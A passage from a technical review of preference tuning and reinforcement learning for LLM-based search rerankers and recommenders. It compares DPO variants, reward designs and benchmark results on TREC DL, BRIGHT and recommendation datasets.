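| Base, AMaPO | 58.6 | 25.4 | 26.4 |
| Instruct, DPO | 53.4 | 15.1 | 40.3 |
| Instruct, SimPO | 55.7 | 22.4 | 44.7 |
| Instruct, AMaPO | 56.5 | 24.0 | 46.1 |

For each starting model, the method with the higher ranking accuracy also had the higher win rate. This pattern did not hold across starting models, as the instruction-tuned versions were slightly less accurate but won about twice as often. Ranking accuracy may therefore help a developer choose between methods for one model, but it is a poor way to compare different models.

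Accuracy was higher on UltraFeedback pairs like those used in training, at 65 to 82 per cent for DPO and 77 to 84 per cent for SimPO and AMaPO. The methods are not strictly comparable, because Deng and colleagues normalise for length when measuring accuracy for those two but not for DPO.

### When the model cannot represent the right order

The ideal-accuracy formula assumes that training can adjust every output's probability independently, but in a real network the same parameters affect many outputs. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can therefore reverse a correct preference even with unlimited, error-free comparisons.

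The example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities in proportion to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. At the start, θ = 0 and all three are equally likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO raises θ to make A more probable than C, which also makes B, the best response, less probable. At θ = 0.5, the probabilities are 0.51 for A, 0.19 for B and 0.31 for C, and the average reward has fallen from 1 to 0.88. If most comparisons had been between A and B, DPO would have lowered θ and favoured B.

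RLHF with an accurate reward model would avoid this, because it maximises the average reward of what the policy writes, however often each pair appears in the data. Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, gives each training response an extra adjustable number to absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot represent. They tuned models on UltraFeedback and measured how often each gave the better response in RewardBench 2 the higher score. Relative to the untuned model, this rate rose by 14 per cent with DPO and 32 per cent with AuxDPO for Llama 3.1 8B. For the smaller Qwen3 0.6B, it fell by 8 per cent with DPO and rose by 18 per cent with AuxDPO.

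### Whether training on lists helps

Zhou and colleagues designed DRPO, their NDCG-based loss, partly in response to the low ranking accuracies reported in 2024. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, tested directly whether list losses improve how the tuned policy orders answers. They had five models answer each prompt, ranked the answers with a Skywork reward model, and kept only rankings with clear gaps between the scores. They then ranked the same answers by the tuned policy's average log-probability per token and compared that order with the reward model's.

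The table shows the rank correlation for Qwen2.5 0.5B, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

| Training | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.031 |
| DPO on pairs | 0.100 |
| Plackett-Luce version of DPO | 0.113 |
| New list loss, total variation | 0.149 |
| New list loss, reverse KL | 0.165 |

Using the whole list with the Plackett-Luce model therefore helped very little, and on two other models it added only 0.005. The new losses did better. They treat high-ranked and low-ranked answers as samples from two distributions and train the policy to tell them apart. The last two rows use different measures of the distance between the distributions. The best of the new losses still raised pairwise accuracy only from 51.6 to 56.7 per cent.

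Haldar and colleagues also derived the condition for a fully trained policy to rank a whole list correctly. For every neighbouring pair that the reference model ranks in the wrong order, β must be at most the learned preference divided by the logarithm of the reference model's ratio. The same calculation gave 0.18 in the earlier example. One badly misranked pair can therefore force a very low β for the entire list, which weakens the KL penalty everywhere.

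### Why the order matters more for a recommender

A chatbot will almost certainly never write either of the two long responses in a stored comparison word for word, so which one has the higher probability doesn't directly affect the user. The same is largely true of a reranker that outputs a single ranking, such as *GReF* (2025), which uses DPO's loss.

When a recommender sorts titles by probability, users see any mistakes in the policy's ranking. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives a popular thriller a probability of 0.10 and *Arrival*, which Mira would prefer, 0.02. DPO then halves the thriller's probability to 0.05 and doubles *Arrival*'s to 0.04. The loss on the pair has fallen, but Mira still sees the thriller ranked above *Arrival*.

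Older recommenders trained with BPR do not have this problem because their loss depends on the same scores that determine the ranking, so any loss below 0.69 on a pair means that the pair is in the right order. DPO has this property only if the reference model gives the preferred title at least as high a probability as the other. Developers can get closer to it by lowering β or by ignoring the reference model where it is wrong, but both changes weaken the protection against drifting too far from the reference model.

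DPO may still correct more pairs in recommendation than in dialogue. Titles have only a few tokens, so the reference model's ratios should be far smaller than for long replies, and the thresholds easier to reach. Chen and colleagues trained models only on dialogue, so their figure of under 10 per cent does not apply to recommendation. Recommendation tests also measure the order more directly. When a system suggests its most probable title, hit rate@1 counts a success only if the right title is more probable than every other candidate, which is stricter than requiring a single pair to be ranked correctly.

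## Reordering search results

A reranker outputs the order that users see, so developers can reward that order directly. They can calculate the reward by applying a measure such as NDCG to relevance labels or by having a reward model score the output. Most recent rerankers use labels.

### Four ways to ask for an order

Suppose a fast retrieval system has found 100 passages and only the top ten matter to the user. The table shows how many times a language model must run to find those ten.

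| Format | Task in each call | Calls for 100 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | Score one passage | 100 |
| Pairwise | Pick the better of two | 945 with bubble sort, 4,950 to compare every pair |
| Setwise | Pick the best of 20 | 15 to 25 |
| Listwise | Write out an order for 20 | 9 |

Bubble sort works up from the bottom of the list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. The first pass takes 99 comparisons and brings the best passage to the top, the second takes 98, and so on.

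*Rank-R1* (Zhuang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the setwise format. It arranges the passages in a heap, a tree in which each passage is better than those directly below it, so the best passage is at the top. The method removes that passage, repairs the tree and takes the next one from the top. If each call compares a passage with the 19 below it, building the tree takes six or seven calls and each repair takes one or two.

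Listwise rerankers usually handle long lists with a sliding window, a method *RankLLM* (2025) describes. The model reorders the last 20 passages, moves the window up ten places, reorders the 20 passages now in it, and repeats this until it reaches the top of the list. The best ten passages from each window move on to the next, so one pass settles only the top ten, and sorting the whole list takes ten passes.

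A relevant passage that starts at position 95 must finish in the top half of eight consecutive windows to reach the last one. *Rank-without-GPT* (2023) found that many relevant passages moved up only within their first window or the next. Even so, its listwise reranker drew its top results from a wider range of starting positions than a pointwise reranker did.

The number of calls is only a rough guide to speed. Each listwise call needs the result of the one before, whereas a pointwise reranker can score all the passages at once. *ERANK* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a pointwise reranker six times faster than listwise ones. *ReasonRank* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports a listwise reranker 2 to 2.7 times faster than Rank1, a pointwise model of the same size. Rank1 writes out its reasoning for every passage, while ReasonRank does so once per window. But *ERANK* also reports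 that Rank1 is about as fast as its own model, so which type is faster probably depends on how many passages the hardware can process in parallel.

### Rewards calculated from labels

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *REARANK*, trained a listwise reranker on only 179 search queries, for which people had graded passages from 0 to 3. For each query, they drew 20 passages at random from the top 100 found by BM25, a standard word-matching formula, and repeated this 50 times. After removing unsuitable sets, they had about 12,000 training examples. They then used GRPO, with this reward for the order:

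$$r_{\text{rank}}=\frac{N_{\text{new}}-N_{\text{start}}}{N_{\text{best}}-N_{\text{start}}}$$

Here N is the NDCG@10 of the passages in the model's order, the starting order or the best possible order. In the five-result example in the first section, moving one relevant result to the top raised NDCG from 0.62 to 0.85. The best possible value was 1, so the reward is 0.60. The total reward is 0.8 times this reward, plus 0.1 if the output has separate sections for reasoning and answer, and 0.1 if the answer is a properly written list. If the output in the example meets both format conditions, its total reward is 0.68.

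Zhang and colleagues also tried simpler rewards. Average NDCG@10 on two sets of web searches was 70.9 with plain NDCG as the reward (multiplying scores by 100, as is usual), 71.5 with the gain over the starting order, and 72.0 with the scaled gain. They explain the differences by the variance and size of the rewards. But all the outputs in a GRPO group have the same starting order, so subtracting its score cannot change their advantages. The difference between 70.9 and 71.5 may therefore be chance. (In one place the paper describes normalising over the batch instead, in which case the form of the reward would matter.)

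Rank-R1 has a simpler reward. The model receives 20 passages, one of which a person has labelled as relevant. The reward is 1 if the model picks that passage and follows the required format, and 0 otherwise. This suits the training data, the web search collection MS MARCO, which has only about one labelled passage per query and so no full ranking to compare against.

An all-or-nothing reward wastes many samples. If the model picks correctly 90 per cent of the time, all eight outputs in a group will be correct in 43 per cent of cases. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from that group. In *RLRank*, Palchaudhuri and Yashwanth identify this problem and solve it by giving partial rewards.

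### Rewarding a pointwise score for its place in the list

ERank scores each passage separately, from 0 to 10, but its reward depends on how that score compares with the scores of other passages. For each query, the model scores 20 passages five times each, and the training procedure sorts all 100 scores together. The table shows a smaller case with a relevant passage A and an irrelevant passage B, each scored twice.

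| Passage | Score | Position | Reward | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 divided by its position |
| B | 7 | 2 | −1 | Penalty for an irrelevant passage above a relevant one |
| A | 6 | 3 | 0.33 | 1 divided by its position |
| B | 3 | 4 | 0.99 | Close to 1 if near the score from the supervised model, here 2 |

GRPO then compares the two scores for the same passage, so it makes a 9 more likely for A and a 3 more likely for B.

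Cai and colleagues compared this reward with two others, starting each time from the same supervised 4-billion-parameter model. The average covers four groups of tests, one of which uses a measure other than NDCG.

| Reward | Average | Web search | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 32.8 | 68.1 | 22.0 |
| Pointwise: match a larger model's score | 31.1 | 62.6 | 22.3 |
| Listwise, based on NDCG | 33.8 | 67.6 | 21.5 |
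| Listwise, based on position | 33.8 | 68.9 | 22.7 |

The pointwise reward made the model worse on average, while both listwise rewards improved it. However, the pointwise reward came from another model's scores, and the listwise rewards came mainly from relevance labels. Because the experiment changed both the source and the form of the reward, it cannot show which caused the difference.

*QReason* (2026) found that pointwise and listwise rewards can complement each other. It trains a model to rewrite the query before reranking, and removing either reward lowered the model's score by about 1.3 points.

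### A reward suited to sliding windows

NDCG can be the wrong target for a single window. Liu and colleagues give the example of a window with two relevant passages. Placing them 1st and 11th gives an NDCG@10 of 0.61, while placing them 9th and 10th gives 0.36. But only the top ten passages move on, so the higher-scoring order permanently loses a relevant passage and the lower-scoring one keeps both.

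ReasonRank's reward therefore adds recall@10, the share of relevant passages ranked in the top ten. With equal weights, the first order scores 0.61 + 0.5 = 1.11 and the second scores 0.36 + 1 = 1.36. A third term rewards similarity to a reference ranking, with more weight on the top of the list. The reward still evaluates one window at a time, but it no longer favours an order that harms the next window.

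Most of ReasonRank's labels came from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 instead of people. For questions from StackExchange, a question-and-answer network, DeepSeek-R1 was given the accepted answer when it selected the relevant passages. It then ranked the passages without that answer, and the researchers kept only examples where the ranking largely agreed with the selection. Skipping this check lowered the final score by 1.5 points on BRIGHT, a benchmark of hard questions.

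### A reward from a learned model

Samarinas and Zamani (2025) used a reward model in *Distillation and Refinement of Reasoning in Small Language Models for Document Re-ranking*. Their 3-billion-parameter pointwise reranker, InteRank, explains how a passage relates to the query and then labels it 0, 1 or 2. InteRank first learned to imitate explanations and labels from a 70-billion-parameter model, so the method needed no human relevance labels.

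In the next stage, InteRank generated eight explanations with labels for each passage, and a reward model scored them. The researchers rescaled each group of scores to run from 0 to 1 and discarded outputs below 0.85. They then trained InteRank to reproduce the rest, weighting each output by the cube of its score.

Samarinas and Zamani took this reward from a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters, which gives a single score and writes no reasoning. They chose it because it did well on RewardBench and agreed with larger language models about which explanations were better. *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Wei, Song and colleagues, 2026) incorrectly describes the reward as coming from a reasoning model.

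The first round of this training raised average NDCG@10 on BRIGHT from 20.3 to 21.5, and the second lowered it to 20.4. In the second round, the score fell in all seven subjects from StackExchange and rose in four of the five coding and mathematics sets. The rise and fall in the average resembles overoptimisation, but this was a single run, and overoptimisation does not explain the gains in mathematics. The reward model scored each output separately, so it could give a high score to a convincing explanation of a wrong label.

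### Why most rerankers use labels, and when a reward model might help

Wei and colleagues compare seven rerankers trained with reinforcement learning, and attribute the reward to a reward model only for InteRank. When labels exist, the reward can be NDCG calculated from them. This takes almost no computation, uses the same measure as the tests, and leaves no reward model to train or exploit.

Most passages don't have a label, so in MS MARCO a model gets no reward for picking an unlabelled passage that is just as good as the labelled one. Similarly, recommending *Arrival* counts as a mistake if the film is missing from Mira's history. A reward model could grade the unlabelled passages. Palchaudhuri and Yashwanth use no labels and take their reward from a cross-encoder, a model that reads the query and passage together and scores how well they match.

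Such a reward should be harder to exploit than one for summaries, because a reranker can only rearrange existing passages and cannot write strange text that the reward model overrates. This protection disappears if the reward also covers a written explanation, as InteRank's does. Errors in the reward would still matter. They may have affected ERank, which was trained to copy a larger model's scores, since the earlier tests of language models as judges showed that they tend to overrate relevance.

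### Results on web searches and hard questions

Two benchmarks recur in this work, TREC Deep Learning (TREC DL) and BRIGHT. TREC DL consists of ordinary web searches, such as whether goldfish grow. Its 2019 and 2020 editions have 43 and 54 queries, according to *Rank-K* (2025), but people assessed about 210 passages for each query. BRIGHT has 1,384 queries whose answers may share few words with the question. One query is about how many guests a party needs to ensure that four of them either all know each other or are all strangers, and the relevant passage states Ramsey's theorem, a result about networks.

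The table gives NDCG@10, averaged over both years for TREC DL. "First stage" is the score of the order before reranking.

| Reranker and base model | Training data | TREC DL, untrained | TREC DL, trained | BRIGHT, first stage | BRIGHT, untrained | BRIGHT, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REARANK, Qwen2.5 7B | 179 queries | 65.5 | 72.0 | 13.7 | 15.0 | 17.7 |
| Rank-R1, Qwen2.5 7B | About 72,000 queries | 67.4 | 71.5 | 13.7 | 15.0 | 16.4 |
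| Rank-R1, Qwen2.5 14B | About 72,000 queries | 66.8 | 70.6 | 13.7 | 19.3 | 20.5 |
| ERank, Qwen3 4B | 14,799 queries | 39.0 | 68.9 | 13.7 | 3.6 | 22.7 |
| InteRank, Llama 3.2 3B | 20,000 question-answer pairs | – | – | 18.0 | 13.6 | 21.5 |
| ReasonRank, Qwen2.5 7B | About 13,000 examples | – | – | 30.6 | – | 35.7 |

All the trained rerankers improved on the first-stage order. REARANK needed far fewer queries than Rank-R1, although its queries had much more detailed labels. ERank's base model ranked passages much worse than BM25, so much of its gain probably came from learning to give usable scores at all.

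ReasonRank scored high on BRIGHT largely because it started from a stronger retrieval system, which searched with queries rewritten by GPT-4. Such changes to the first stage can raise scores more than the reranker does. In tests by Zhuang and colleagues, expanding the queries with GPT-4 raised BM25's score from 13.7 to 27.0 before any reranking. Starting from that list, a Rank-R1 with 32 billion parameters reached 37.6. Rank-K, which learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and ranking, reached 33.3, but it had a different base model and training data.

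Results for the same reranker also vary between laboratories. Liu and colleagues measured 31.8 on BRIGHT when REARANK reordered the top 100 results, while Cai and colleagues measured 27.5 with the same retrieval system and number of results. This difference is larger than most of the gains in this section, so comparisons within one paper are more reliable.

### How much the reward itself adds

The next table compares SFT with reinforcement learning (RL) on the same base model. In some tests RL replaced SFT, and in others it followed SFT.

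| Reranker | Role of RL | TREC DL, SFT | TREC DL, RL | BRIGHT, SFT | BRIGHT, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REARANK 7B | Replaced SFT | 66.7 | 72.0 | 14.7 | 17.7 |
| Rank-R1 3B | Replaced SFT | 71.1 | 67.0 | 10.1 | 10.8 |
| Rank-R1 7B | Replaced SFT | 70.8 | 71.5 | 16.7 | 16.4 |
| Rank-R1 14B | Replaced SFT | 72.0 | 70.6 | 16.7 | 20.5 |
| ERank 4B | Followed SFT | 68.1 | 68.9 | 22.0 | 22.7 |
| ReasonRank 7B | Followed SFT | – | – | 33.2 | 35.7 |
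| InteRank 3B, learned reward | Followed SFT | – | – | 20.3 | 21.5 |

The last three rows are the best evidence on the reward, because both versions write out their reasoning and the second continues from the first. The gains on BRIGHT are 0.7, 2.6 and 1.2 points. For ReasonRank, a reward of NDCG alone would have added about 1 point, and the other two terms added the remaining 1.5. On TREC DL, ERank gained only 0.8 points. Changing the scoring scale made more difference in a separate test with a larger untuned model, where replacing yes-or-no judgements with scores from 0 to 10 raised the result from 60.9 to 66.1.

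In the other rows, the RL models write out their reasoning and the SFT models do not, so the comparison mixes two changes. The 14-billion-parameter Rank-R1 beat its SFT counterpart by 3.8 points on BRIGHT. But before RL, the same model scored 19.3 when prompted to reason first, so RL added only 1.2 points. SFT on web searches lowered the non-reasoning model's score from 18.0 to 16.7.

The Rank-R1 models also trained on only 18 per cent of the data SFT used. RL learned more from the first few thousand queries, but the two methods had similar results once both had used 5 to 7 per cent of the data. Small differences between them are unreliable. In the paper's first version, Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2025) reported that SFT beat RL by about a point on TREC DL at 7 billion parameters, but in the 2026 version RL leads by about the same amount.

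REARANK has the largest lead over SFT on TREC DL, at 5.3 points. With written reasoning turned off, it still leads by 1.5 points, so most of the advantage depends on the reasoning. Part of the rest may be because SFT treats every order except the one in its data as wrong, even though swapping passages with the same grade doesn't change NDCG.

*ProRank* (Li, Shakir and colleagues, 2025) compares SFT with GRPO for training a pointwise model with 500 million parameters to answer 1 for relevant or 0 for irrelevant. Neither version writes out its reasoning, and GRPO used rewards for accuracy and format. A second, supervised stage then taught the model finer scores. Across 14 search datasets, the GRPO version averaged 55.6 and the SFT version 54.1. Three datasets, one of duplicate questions and two of fact-checking, account for the whole difference, while gains and losses on the other 11 cancel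 out.

None of these comparisons includes the same model trained with DPO, so they do not show whether preference tuning on pairs of passages would work as well as reinforcement learning.

### Whether written reasoning helps

Liu and colleagues trained ReasonRank with and without written reasoning. The table gives NDCG@10 on BRIGHT.

| | SFT only | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|
| Order only | 33.0 | 33.6 |
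| Reasoning, then order | 33.2 | 35.7 |

Adding reasoning to a model that had only imitated DeepSeek-R1 barely helped, as did using reinforcement learning on a model that wrote no reasoning. Together, they added 2.8 points, probably because reasoning gives the model more ways to reach an order and reinforcement learning strengthens those that work.

An example from Rank-R1 suggests how training changes the way the model ranks passages. For the query "common minerals list", the untrained model described the passages one by one and chose one about mica, a single mineral. After training, it focused on the most relevant passages, compared them and chose correctly.

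The other evidence is mixed. With reasoning turned off, REARANK scored 3.8 points lower on TREC DL and 1.3 lower on BRIGHT, but it had never been trained in that mode. Turning reasoning off in Qwen3 32B, a general model, changed its results by less than a point. InteRank fell from 21.5 to 14.4 without explanations, but the version without explanations was a weak baseline because it scored below the first-stage ranking, which scored 18.0.

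Longer reasoning does not seem to help. Zhang and colleagues ran REARANK 50 times on each of a set of biology questions and found no clear relation between the length of its reasoning and the quality of its ranking. During Rank-R1's training, rewards rose while output length stayed about the same.

Reasoning also takes a lot of computation. REARANK generates about 850 tokens per window, or more than 7,000 for a list of 100 passages. QReason reduces this by reasoning once per query. A reranker that generates R tokens of reasoning and O tokens of ranking for each of K windows generates K(R + O) tokens in total. QReason generates one rewritten query of R′ tokens and adds it to the prompt for every window, so the total falls to R′ + KO. Fan, Chen and colleagues designed TFRank, a small pointwise model that learns from examples of reasoning, to avoid the computation that written reasoning requires.

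For simpler searches, a reranker may not need to generate any text. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims to match with evidence, the smallest ProRank model scored 77.2 and finished in three minutes. GPT-5.1, rating the same passages one at a time without special training, scored 71.4 and took almost six hours.

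## Recommending items: tests on public datasets

Researchers usually test a recommender on stored user histories by hiding an item that the user went on to choose and checking how highly the model ranks it. Two such tests of DPO gave opposite results. In 2024, Chen, Tan and colleagues found that DPO generally improved a recommender that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. In June 2026, Zhu and colleagues found that plain DPO did worse than supervised fine-tuning on all three of their datasets.

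### From a user's history to a ranking

In the S-DPO tests, the model picks one title from the candidates in its prompt, and an answer is valid if it names one of them. This format shows only the model's first choice, so Chen, Tan and colleagues report hit rate@1 rather than NDCG.

Zhu and colleagues instead rank the whole catalogue by each title's probability given the history. The model processes the history once and reuses the stored results for every title. Most of the remaining work is comparing tokens with each other, which for a prompt of P tokens and c titles of T tokens each grows roughly as:

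$$P^2+cPT+cT^2$$

With a 500-token prompt and 10-token titles, scoring 20 titles adds about 40 per cent to the compute needed to process the prompt. Scoring 4,500 titles takes about 90 times as much compute as the prompt, so testing on a short list requires much less.

Other systems avoid scoring every title. BigRec, a supervised method, lets the model write a title freely and then matches it to a real item. A model can also write a whole list of recommendations, or a query for an ordinary search engine.

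Chen, Tan and colleagues build preference pairs by drawing the negatives from the other candidates in the prompt. Zhu and colleagues use films with star ratings, treating five-star films as preferred and random unrated films as negatives. Hours spent on a game or the number of times a user played an artist can replace ratings where users give none.

### Picking one title out of 21

Chen, Tan and colleagues tuned Llama 2 7B on histories from Goodreads (books), LastFM (music) and MovieLens (films). Each test prompt contained the right item and 20 random items the user had not interacted with, so a random guess would be right about 5 per cent of the time. In the main results, S-DPO had a hit rate@1 of 0.661 on Goodreads, compared with 0.529 for LLaRA, the best supervised baseline. The table shows a separate comparison of DPO and S-DPO, with LLaRA added.

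| Method | Goodreads | LastFM | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaRA (supervised) | 0.529 | 0.451 | 0.474 |
| DPO, one negative | 0.638 | 0.634 | 0.495 |
| DPO, three negatives | 0.663 | 0.641 | 0.495 |
| S-DPO, three negatives | 0.666 | 0.648 | 0.526 |

On Goodreads, most of S-DPO's lead over LLaRA comes from DPO with a single negative, and most of the rest comes from using three negatives. Replacing separate pairs with the softmax loss added only 0.003. On MovieLens, the rates correspond to whole numbers of test users out of 95, so S-DPO's lead over DPO amounts to three users.

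LLaRA is also a different system, which feeds item representations from a conventional recommender into the language model. Comparing a model with its own supervised starting point shows the effect of preference tuning more clearly. Chen, Tan and colleagues report this comparison for three other base models.

| Base model and dataset | Supervised | DPO | S-DPO, eight negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
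| Llama 1 7B, LastFM | 0.598 | 0.608 | 0.637 |
| Mistral 7B, LastFM | 0.783 | 0.742 | 0.782 |
| Pythia 2.8B, LastFM | 0.161 | 0.190 | 0.220 |
| Llama 1 7B, MovieLens | 0.390 | 0.379 | 0.453 |
| Mistral 7B, MovieLens | 0.421 | 0.442 | 0.495 |
| Pythia 2.8B, MovieLens | 0.105 | 0.127 | 0.147 |

DPO lowered the hit rate in two of the six cases. S-DPO raised it in five and left it almost unchanged in the sixth, Mistral on LastFM, which was also the strongest supervised model. S-DPO's gains on LastFM were at most 6 points, far less than the 21-point lead over LLaRA in the main results.

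Part of that 21-point lead may come from differences in how the systems were tested. The LastFM rates for the supervised systems all match whole numbers of cases out of 122, a tenth of the 1,220 histories in the dataset. S-DPO gave valid answers in 99.92 per cent of cases, which is impossible with 122 cases, so its result must come from a larger test set or an average of several runs.

### Ranking the whole catalogue

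Zhu and colleagues compared methods on Goodreads, a larger MovieLens dataset and Reddit-V2, in which people ask for film suggestions in conversation. The table gives NDCG@5 for two sizes of Qwen 2.5, with standard errors of 0.002 to 0.0035.

| Method | Goodreads, 0.5B | Goodreads, 3B | MovieLens, 0.5B | MovieLens, 3B | Reddit, 0.5B | Reddit, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigRec (supervised) | 0.078 | 0.111 | 0.066 | 0.075 | 0.104 | 0.123 |
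| DPO | 0.039 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.056 | 0.082 | 0.092 |
| S-DPO | 0.076 | 0.118 | 0.059 | 0.063 | 0.093 | 0.104 |
| DPO on all pairs | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.062 | 0.067 | 0.096 | 0.115 |
| Mult-DPO | 0.095 | 0.129 | 0.065 | 0.075 | 0.110 | 0.137 |

Plain DPO came last in every column. With the smaller model on Goodreads, it scored half as high as BigRec, while Mult-DPO clearly beat BigRec. On MovieLens, Mult-DPO only matched BigRec with both model sizes.

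On MovieLens with the smaller model, NDCG@20 was 0.096 for BigRec, 0.105 for S-DPO and 0.110 for Mult-DPO. Preference tuning therefore brought more of the users' favourite films into the top 20, although it did not improve the top five.

Much of Mult-DPO's advantage over S-DPO on Goodreads comes from using several liked items for each user. Applying DPO to every pair of a liked item and a negative also does this, and it achieved about half the improvement with the smaller model. With the larger model, Mult-DPO led this pairwise method by 0.004, which is about one standard error.

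### What may explain the conflict

The two tests involve different tasks. Suppose a model always ranks the right book 93rd in a catalogue of 4,500. About 66 per cent of the time, a random set of 20 competitors would include none of the 92 books ranked above it. The model would have a hit rate@1 of 0.66, the same as S-DPO on Goodreads, but an NDCG@5 of 0 on the whole catalogue.

A model can therefore do well on the short list by separating plausible items from random ones. To do well on the whole catalogue, it must also order the plausible items correctly, and it learns little about that from random negatives. In this example, a random negative has only a 2 per cent chance of being one of the 92 books that the model wrongly ranks higher. DPO uses only one random negative per training example, so it has the fewest opportunities to correct these mistakes.

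Tests by another group support this explanation. *What Makes LLMs Effective Sequential Recommenders?* (Ouyang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) used lists of 20 candidates, and DPO beat supervised fine-tuning on all five datasets with both base models. But DPO can also help when a model ranks a whole catalogue. *Listwise Preference Alignment Optimization for Tail Item Recommendation* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding DPO's loss to the ordinary training loss of a conventional recommender consistently improved its ranking of all items. The ordinary loss may have prevented the damage that DPO can do alone.

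The model that training starts from may also matter, and Zhu and colleagues are unclear about theirs. They say Mult-DPO starts from the same supervised model as BigRec. But they also explain why certain settings worked best by saying that the reference model lacks information about users' behaviour, which would fit an untuned model better. If DPO did start from an untuned model, its low score shows that comparisons are a poor substitute for supervised training, not that DPO harms a model that has already had supervised training.

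Model size and training settings also differ. On Goodreads, DPO's score rose from 50 per cent of BigRec's with the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 78 per cent with the 3-billion-parameter model. S-DPO went from slightly below BigRec to slightly above it. Chen, Tan and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model, so part of the conflict may disappear with larger models. Their learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was also ten times as high.

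The values of β are even further apart. Chen, Tan and colleagues used 1 and found that much lower values reduced both the hit rate and the share of valid answers. Zhu and colleagues chose β for each method on separate validation data, and the best value for Mult-DPO on Goodreads was 0.005. Suppose training has made a negative title 100 times as probable as it was under the reference model. With β at 1, it counts 100 times as much in the loss as a negative title whose probability has not changed, but with β at 0.005 it counts only 1.02 times as much. Such a low β therefore removes almost all the emphasis on hard negatives. It also lets the policy move very far from the reference model, which makes sense if the reference model is poor at predicting what users like.

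Neither paper varies these factors one at a time. The most useful next experiment would score the same tuned models on both the short list and the whole catalogue. I suspect the easy competitors explain more of the conflict than the choice of hit rate or NDCG does, but the published results can't separate the two effects.

### When more negatives make a recommender worse

Chen, Tan and colleagues found that S-DPO kept improving as they raised the number of negatives to 15, the most they tried. Adding negatives does not help with every loss. *Dynamic Post Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares S-DPO with DMPO, which subtracts the average implicit reward of the negatives from that of the chosen item. The table gives hit rate@1 on LastFM, again with 20 random competitors.

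| Number of negatives | DMPO | S-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.622 | 0.639 |
| 19 | 0.594 | 0.675 |

DMPO peaked at 0.633 with three negatives and then declined, although its training loss kept falling. This happened because DMPO averages the rewards of the negatives. Suppose the chosen item has an implicit reward of 0, one hard negative has a reward of 1 and nine easy negatives each have −2. The negatives average −1.7, so the loss is already low and the hard negative gets a downward push of only 0.015. S-DPO, which focuses on hard negatives, gives it a push of 0.55.

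Hu and colleagues' remedy, DynamicPO, trains only on negatives whose probability under the model is near or above that of the chosen item. If any negatives have a higher probability than the chosen item, the method uses those. Otherwise it sorts the negatives into three groups by probability and uses the highest group. On average, it selected 3.4 of 15 negatives. It also adjusts β for each negative.

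This raised DMPO's hit rate from 0.585 to 0.666 on LastFM and from 0.535 to 0.673 on Goodreads. Simply keeping the three most probable negatives gave 0.649 and 0.665, so most of the benefit comes from leaving out the easy negatives. The method helped S-DPO much less, adding 0.005 to 0.007 on three datasets. Such a difference means little, because the DMPO and S-DPO results in the first row of the table differ by 0.017 even though both methods are plain DPO when there is only one negative.

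Zhu and colleagues tested Mult-DPO with hard negatives. They drew new negatives at the start of each pass through the data, favouring titles to which the current model gave a high probability. This improved NDCG on Goodreads. They adapted the idea from SPRec, a self-play method that uses the model's own recommendations as negatives to reduce bias. Like other hard negatives, these may include false negatives.

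### Popular and rare items

The choice of negatives also affects which items a system promotes, and drawing them uniformly at random leads it to favour popular items. Li and colleagues' method, LPO4Rec, counters this by drawing negatives only from popular items, and most often from those the model currently ranks highest. It also weights an example about 2.7 times as heavily as the others if the user chose a rare item.

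LPO4Rec was tested on Amazon's beauty, toy and sports products by ranking the whole catalogue. The most popular fifth of items counted as popular and the rest as rare. For rare items, LPO4Rec improved on DPO by up to 50 per cent while using 18 per cent less memory. It also did better than every other method tested on all items together, so the gain for rare items did not worsen the overall ranking.

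These tests used a small network of the same type as SASRec, a widely used conventional recommender, rather than a language model. A language model also has popularity biases from its initial training, which these negatives might or might not correct.

### How much and how recently a user liked something

S-DPO treats a book the user loved and one they found tolerable as equally preferred. Ouyang and colleagues first tested whether including the strength of a preference in the prompt matters, using only supervised fine-tuning. Adding disliked items to the history gave the best results when ratings were included, but made predictions worse when they were not, because the model could not distinguish the disliked items from the liked ones.

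Their preference-tuning method, RecPO, also uses this information in the loss. It requires the implicit reward of the preferred item to exceed that of each negative by a margin:

$$\lambda\,\frac{s_+/\sqrt{\Delta_+}}{s_-/\sqrt{\Delta_-}}$$

Here s is an item's rating, Δ is the item's distance from the current point in the user's history, and λ scales the margin. Suppose the user's next book gets five stars and a book three places later gets two, so Δ is 1 for the first and 4 for the second. The margin is λ × 5/1, or 5λ. If the second book also had a Δ of 1 and got four stars, the margin would be only 1.25λ. Random negatives, which have no rating or date, get default values. With λ at 0, the loss is the same as S-DPO's.

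The table gives hit rate@1 for Llama 3 8B with 20 candidates. The top row shows the best of three conventional recommenders on each dataset.

| Method | MovieLens | Amazon Books | BeerAdvocate | Steam | LastFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best conventional model | 0.271 | 0.156 | 0.380 | 0.459 | 0.672 |
| Supervised | 0.248 | 0.445 | 0.265 | 0.312 | 0.508 |
| DPO | 0.281 | 0.505 | 0.441 | 0.334 | 0.572 |
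| S-DPO | 0.290 | 0.507 | 0.470 | 0.359 | 0.572 |
| RecPO | 0.345 | 0.580 | 0.577 | 0.467 | 0.683 |

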